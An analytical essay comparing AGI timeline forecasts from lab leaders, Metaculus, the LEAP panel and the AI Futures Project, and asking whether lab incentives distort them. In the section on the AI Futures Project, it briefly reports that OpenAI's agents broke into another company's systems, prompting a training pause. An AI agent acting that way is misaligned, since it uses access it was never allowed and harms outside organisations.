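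Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had made a much bolder statement three days earlier, at a press briefing for the release of the model GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had used the term) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from the briefing quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

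Brockman's remark is hard to reconcile with the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which covers most paid work. A month after Astra's release, OpenAI's agents were finishing fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. AI research may be harder than most paid work, so this result doesn't disprove the claim that the threshold has already been passed, but it offers poor support for it.

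### Hassabis moves to 2028 or 2029

Demis Hassabis still gives dates for AGI itself, and he uses a stricter definition than Brockman seems to. In October 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away and that he was "updating nearer and nearer". Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* puts this at roughly 2028 or 2029. Hassabis gave no probability.

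By then, Hassabis had become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chair of Google DeepMind (ANI, *Alphabet AI Shakeup*, 2026). Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the reorganisation on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the lab. Hassabis called AGI "close at hand" at the time.

The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), in *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* ("From 'three to five years' to 'two to three years', Hassabis predicts AGI will appear sooner"), traces Demis Hassabis's earlier statements from that year. His forecasts look different when converted to calendar years, especially compared with what he said in January 2025.

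| Date of statement | What Hassabis said | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

His October range lies entirely within the one he gave 21 months earlier. When he repeated "three to five years" in June 2026, the implied dates moved about a year and a half later, and his October statement moved them back. He has become more confident, because he has dropped the later part of the old range, but his earliest date for AGI is no sooner than before. However, Kanchwala notes that other outlets attribute longer estimates to him in early 2026, including one at an AI summit in India in February.

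Hassabis still requires AGI to have every human cognitive ability, and he has proposed an "Einstein test" for it. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The system could not simply recall the answer. But almost no physicist alive in 1911 could have passed, so the test requires far more than typical human ability. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because the surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of a modern model's training data, and a system might fail because it had too little to learn from.

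If Hassabis is right about 2028 or 2029, his demanding version of AGI would arrive within about a year of Shane Legg's even-odds date for minimal AGI, which is a much lower bar. Legg expected the two to be at least three years apart.

### Metaculus and the LEAP panel

In 2026, forecasters on Metaculus also moved their dates earlier. For the harder question, which includes a robotics task, the median of their combined forecast was about 2033 at the end of 2025, November 2030 on 26 October 2026, and April 2030 by early December.

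The median for weakly general AI, the easier question, was September 2027. It had already reached 2028 four years earlier, so the date has hardly moved, while the time remaining has shrunk from more than five years to less than one. The middle half of the October forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to November 2029. The first date had already passed a month earlier, which suggests that some users either hadn't updated their forecasts or thought an existing system might qualify.

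The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls this panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, asked it about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AGI here meant a system on sale to the public that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, could beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

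The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median year as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, an event to which each group gave a median probability of 80%. The experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore lower than even:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

On the same assumption, the experts also gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2065. The overall chance by 2065 is therefore about 60% (0.80 × 0.75), which puts the even-odds date between 2050 and 2065, or at about 2057 by linear interpolation. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the median answers to two separate questions, and the median respondent may differ between them. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives about a 40% chance by 2047, so their even-odds date is also later than the published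 one.

The delay could partly come from how the question is defined, since a majority of the panel might be slow to agree that AGI had arrived. That can't explain a gap of decades between the panel and Metaculus users, especially since the LEAP definition has no robotics condition.

The panel's short-range forecasts in the same survey were too cautious. Panellists predicted the longest software task that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by METR, whose trend Jared Kaplan had cited. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress that experts expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks. Software tasks with clear instructions are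 much narrower than "every occupation", so the experts could underestimate progress on METR's benchmark and still be right about AGI. But the same experts had just underestimated the pace of AI, and they gave their AGI dates before the most striking results of 2026.

### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, made the largest forecast change of the year. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates of anyone in the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group defines this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought such a researcher would probably arrive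 in 2027.

The main reason was a report from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8). The same calculation for METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4, so the 1.7 estimate is very uncertain.

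The factor of 1.7 applies to the overall pace of AI progress, not just to how fast employees work. Making every researcher 1.7 times more productive would speed up progress by less than that, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power for experiments. Before the METR report, even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4%.

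The group then made its forecast in several ways. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gave July or September 2027. A projection of how much more work researchers said they got done with AI gave mid-2028, and one based on Anthropic's record of how far it had automated its own research tasks gave late 2027. The group also reused its simulations of AI progress, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in these was February 2027.

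Several of these results rest on figures from one company or on what researchers say about their own productivity, so they are less independent than they look. The February date deserves the least weight because it comes from the small share of simulations that matched a surprising observation, in a model that had just made a bad prediction. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible errors, and listed reasons why the model might have failed without settling on one.

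The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, an assumption that is less safe than it would have been a year earlier. OpenAI paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer, after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But restricting a single model may do little to slow overall progress. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the computing power used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved to other models and made up about 85% of the drop. To make the forecast wrong, a slowdown would probably have to cover a company's whole research programme, or several companies at once.

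### Which forecasts can be compared

| Who | Date of forecast | Milestone | Probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025, repeated September 2026 | Automated AI researcher, under human supervision | None; company target | March 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | "Likely", without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% | Before 2028 |
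| Kaplan | December 2025 | Most white-collar work | None | 2027–2028 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Better than top-tenth professionals at nearly all non-physical work | About 40% | By 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as above | About 40% | By 2047 |
| Legg | December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% | By 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | None | 2028–2029 |
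| Metaculus, easier question | October 2026 | Weakly general AI | 50% | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, harder question | October 2026 | General AI, with robotics | 50% | November 2030 |

The first two rows both concern AI that does AI research. The AI Futures Project's milestone is harder to reach, because the AI must be good enough to replace the best human team, whereas OpenAI's system would still have human supervisors. Yet the AI Futures Project, which is outside the labs, gives the earlier date. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's scientists are less optimistic, since a cautious company might set a public target later than the date it privately expects.

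The forecasts for white-collar work also concern milestones similar enough to compare, but they differ widely. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds of reaching theirs before 2028. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039 for a milestone that is, if anything, easier, although it adds a limit on cost. The LEAP survey came six months earlier, before the METR report, but the experts would have had to change their minds a great deal in that time to close the gap.

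Hassabis's forecast is a looser match for the harder Metaculus question. He requires scientific invention, while the question requires a robot that can assemble a kit, so either milestone could come first. If his range is a central estimate, it is one or two years earlier than the October median. The easier Metaculus question does not match Legg's minimal AGI, because a system could meet the question's short list of conditions and still fail the months of expert probing that Legg wants. Brockman's remark has no row because he named no test that a system could pass or fail.

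## Do the labs' interests distort their forecasts?

Lab scientists who give a date for AGI usually predict it far earlier than the LEAP panel does, and their employers benefit when people believe them. A company that looks close to AGI can raise money on better terms, attract staff who want to be there when it happens, and get governments to listen. 80,000 Hours describes company leaders as a group that "wants to hype their own work and raise funding". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* compared trusting these leaders on AGI with trusting tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco.

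Labs have a real incentive to give early dates, but that doesn't show how many years to add to their forecasts. Some people without this incentive also give early dates. The AI Futures Project sells no AI models, yet it expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before OpenAI's target date for a less capable system. Its members became known for *AI 2027* and so have reputations to protect, but they don't need to impress investors.

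### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, OpenAI also had a contractual interest in whether AGI had arrived. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the terms from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

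The Charter's definition was too loose for a contract worth billions. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The profit test would have made such a declaration harder to defend, but the companies never published the 2023 contract, so it is unclear how much freedom OpenAI had.

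Microsoft (2025) announced new terms that October, and OpenAI (2026) announced the current ones on 27 April.

| Terms | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What depended on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to checks by an independent expert panel | OpenAI's revenue-share payments, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to confidential research methods (until 2030 at the latest) |
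| From April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing: payments run to 2030 under a total cap, and a non-exclusive licence runs to 2032 |

The old clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare early that it had reached AGI, but much less reason to forecast an early date, because only a declaration could release the company from obligations. Declarations stopped having that effect in April 2026, so the clause can't explain why Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that OpenAI had reached AGI, though a wish to impress investors and customers still could.

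### Pachocki's call for slowdowns

Jakub Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* suggests that lab scientists don't say only what helps their employers. Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment (getting AI to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the labs agree on shared safety standards. He also wants those standards to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, adds that Pachocki had signed a July open letter asking the US government to pace AI development.

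If OpenAI slowed down alone, it could lose sales and its position as a leading lab. It would lose less under rules that applied to every lab, since its rivals would have to slow down too. Sam Altman shared the essay and called it important, so OpenAI's management evidently didn't see it as an attack on the business.

Pachocki also thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. Kahn calls this circular, because it makes more powerful AI the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. The argument has some merit, since defenders may need models as good as the attackers', but it would justify continuing to train them at almost any level of danger.

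A lab's warnings about AI can also advertise its models. Pachocki writes that AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and his essay came out three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A worried official and a hopeful investor could both conclude from it that OpenAI has extremely capable models. The essay is fairly good evidence that he believes the danger is real, but he could be wrong, so it doesn't show that AGI is close.

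Shane Legg made his original forecast before DeepMind and the AI boom, when he had no investors to please. But his sincerity is not evidence that people who joined the industry after it attracted heavy investment are sincere too.

### Who joins a lab, and who forecasts

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI within ten years, and that labs hire 50 of those 200 but only 40 of the other 800. Before learning anything at work, 50 of the labs' 90 new employees, or 56%, would expect AGI within ten years, compared with 20% of the whole field. The agreement among most lab researchers would therefore be mainly a result of hiring.

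*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on 40- to 60-minute interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Most of the current lab researchers saw a clear path to AI that could contribute to frontier AI research. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Lab participants said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs, while more sceptical participants said that labs have an incentive to over-promise because they depend on investors.

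Academics face pressure in the other direction. One professor said that in academia, people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Another participant said that talking about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could get an academic "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher thought academics might fear for their funding. So the academics' later dates aren't a neutral baseline for measuring the labs' bias.

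The study is too small and too selective to measure the divide. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% agreed to take part. Ten of the 25 participants were found through referrals and professional contacts. The researchers also used Anthropic's Claude to sort participants' views on the path ahead into categories. Those categories don't measure timelines, since someone can see a clear path and still expect it to take twenty years.

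The labs' best answer to the charge of bias is that their staff know more. 80,000 Hours says that company leaders have the best view of the next generation of AI and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. One of Field and colleagues' participants said that people inside the labs remember past objections that turned out to be false. Early access to results matters, since OpenAI had its first encouraging results on reasoning models more than a year before it released one. But this access helps most with forecasts for the next year or two, because developers can't tell from an unreleased model which problems they will still be stuck on in 2030.

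Many scientists still expect AGI fairly soon after leaving the labs, when they no longer have to please their former employers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, gives some of the earliest dates of any prominent forecaster. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever both gave ranges of 5 to 20 years after leaving Google and OpenAI, and the four former lab researchers in Field and colleagues' study had mixed views. The short timelines of former employees count against the idea that such forecasts are just company policy. They don't rule out the selection effect, because people who joined a lab believing in AGI can leave with the same belief. Some, like Sutskever, also leave to start another AI company.

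Forecasters outside the labs are also self-selected. 80,000 Hours thinks that Metaculus users and the members of Samotsvety are unusually interested in AI. Many people who forecast AGI in their spare time do so because they worry about its dangers, and people who think it is a century away have less reason to make forecasts.

The date of a combined forecast like Metaculus's can also change because different people are taking part, even if nobody has changed their mind. A chart of individuals who each published at least two forecasts between 2023 and April 2026 avoids this problem. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025, Kokotajlo, his colleague Eli Lifland and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, as did Dario Amodei, the physicist who runs Anthropic. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier that year. Everyone in the chart who changed their date between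 January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

Metaculus's date also moved later in 2025, so new users probably weren't the main cause. Amodei's change is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the claim that labs' interests distort their forecasts, because Anthropic was still raising money that year. The chart is rough because it treats several definitions of AGI as equivalent and uses estimated ranges for some people. It also can't correct for selection bias, since people who repeatedly publish AGI forecasts aren't typical.

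### Milestones that are hard to score

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* that no threshold of ability will bring sudden, enormous effects. A company's announcement of AGI would prove much less than a nuclear test, which shows at once that a bomb works. The economic effects would depend on how quickly businesses and governments changed the way they work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect those changes to take decades. People might therefore recognise AGI only in retrospect.

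OpenAI has used several standards for AGI. It has described AGI as a machine that outperforms people at most paid work, reportedly accepted a test based on $100 billion in profit, and agreed to let a panel of experts decide whether AGI has been reached. Its president has since called AGI a "spiritual concept". OpenAI's narrower goal of a "research intern" can also be read loosely or strictly.

Some forecasts are still meaningful when the boundary of AGI is blurred. We can predict that a five-year-old will be an adult in twenty years, even though no exact day marks the start of adulthood. The blur matters more when the transition could last as long as the forecast period. Legg expects three to six years between minimal and full AGI, while Demis Hassabis forecasts AGI in two to three years, so the choice of definition can matter more than anything Hassabis knows about the technology.

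The labs have partly addressed this concern by making narrower claims. Legg has proposed a test for minimal AGI, and OpenAI publishes its agents' success rates on research tasks. Pachocki more or less accepts that matching every human ability is the wrong milestone to track. These narrower claims are easier to check than "AGI by 2028", but OpenAI itself set the goal of building an intern-level AI research assistant, collected the data and announced that it had met the goal.

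### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

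Todd also underestimated AI progress. After joining the LEAP panel in August 2025, he forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems whose answers a computer can check. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025. He says he hadn't fully appreciated that at low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Forecasts that add the same number of points each year will therefore be far too low.

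Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in 2022 experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system did it in July 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
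| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Gold medal at the mathematical olympiad | Experts: 2030; superforecasters: 2035 | 2025 |
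| Solution to a major open maths problem | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | Announced by OpenAI in September 2026 |

The last row shows the largest forecasting error. OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, about 28 years before the median date in the 2024 AI Impacts survey. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

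The LEAP experts came closer, with the median expert giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher and another quarter at about 30% or lower. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had only 17 forecasters and a median of December 2035, though it also required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

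Todd exaggerates when he says "almost everyone" underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where AI reached 72.6%, and their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. People could forecast a year ahead reasonably well, though their larger errors were again underestimates.

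Some forecasters predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. They were grading their own predictions, and the 70–90% range that Todd quotes also comes from their group, so it isn't an independent check.

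### Lab predictions that failed

In March 2025 Amodei told an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it may be writing essentially all of it. He hedged only the second prediction, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the first as a miss. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, and the share could be much higher inside an AI lab than in the rest of the software industry. Still, he could see Anthropic's unreleased models and the deadline was at most six months away, so if such access made lab forecasts reliable, it should have helped here.

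He made a much larger prediction at Davos in January 2025, which is still open. He said AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

Hinton's best-known miss dates from 2016, when he worked part-time at Google. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added in the same talk that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows his advice was bad, but it is weaker evidence against his technical claim, because a hospital can need more radiologists even when software reads some scans better than they do.

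AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions by September 2026. Four had failed, all of them made by people who worked at or ran AI companies. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so this isn't a fair estimate of how often the labs are wrong.

### From benchmarks to AGI

Todd's results are a good reason to distrust forecasters who underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months, but a much weaker reason to believe the labs' predicted dates for AGI.

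The forecasts he scored weren't independent, because most depended on whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate seen since 2024. It did, so the forecasts that missed for that reason are closer to one mistake than to several. If progress had slowed, the superforecasters might have scored best and the company leaders worst. There is some older evidence of the same bias. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

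Benchmarks also favour the kind of work that AI learns fastest. Pachocki says that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, people in the industry hoped in 2025 that training on maths and coding would carry over to messier work, but that year it mostly didn't. AI has improved a great deal since, but a 94% score on FrontierMath is weak evidence that an AI can run a hospital ward or decide which research project to drop.

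The LEAP experts had this sort of difficulty in mind in 2025, when they gave only a 23% chance to a scenario of very rapid progress by 2030. One told the survey team that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it". Todd's own scoring gives them some support, since he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Even a small error in the labs' favour could grow over a longer period. Under Todd's rule, something forecast to take six months can take 18, which is a year longer but also three times as long. Hassabis's forecast puts AGI two to three years from October 2026. A delay of at most a year would mean AGI arrives between late 2028 and late 2030, but tripling his upper figure would move it to late 2035. Eighteen months of results can't show whether delays stay within a year or grow in proportion to the length of the forecast.

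Todd isn't a neutral judge either. He co-founded 80,000 Hours and argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, which many readers dismissed as company hype. A finding that nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred helps to vindicate him, although he published his own forecasting errors too. He also wrote the earlier 80,000 Hours article that called company leaders the "most right recently", so both verdicts are one person's judgement at different times.
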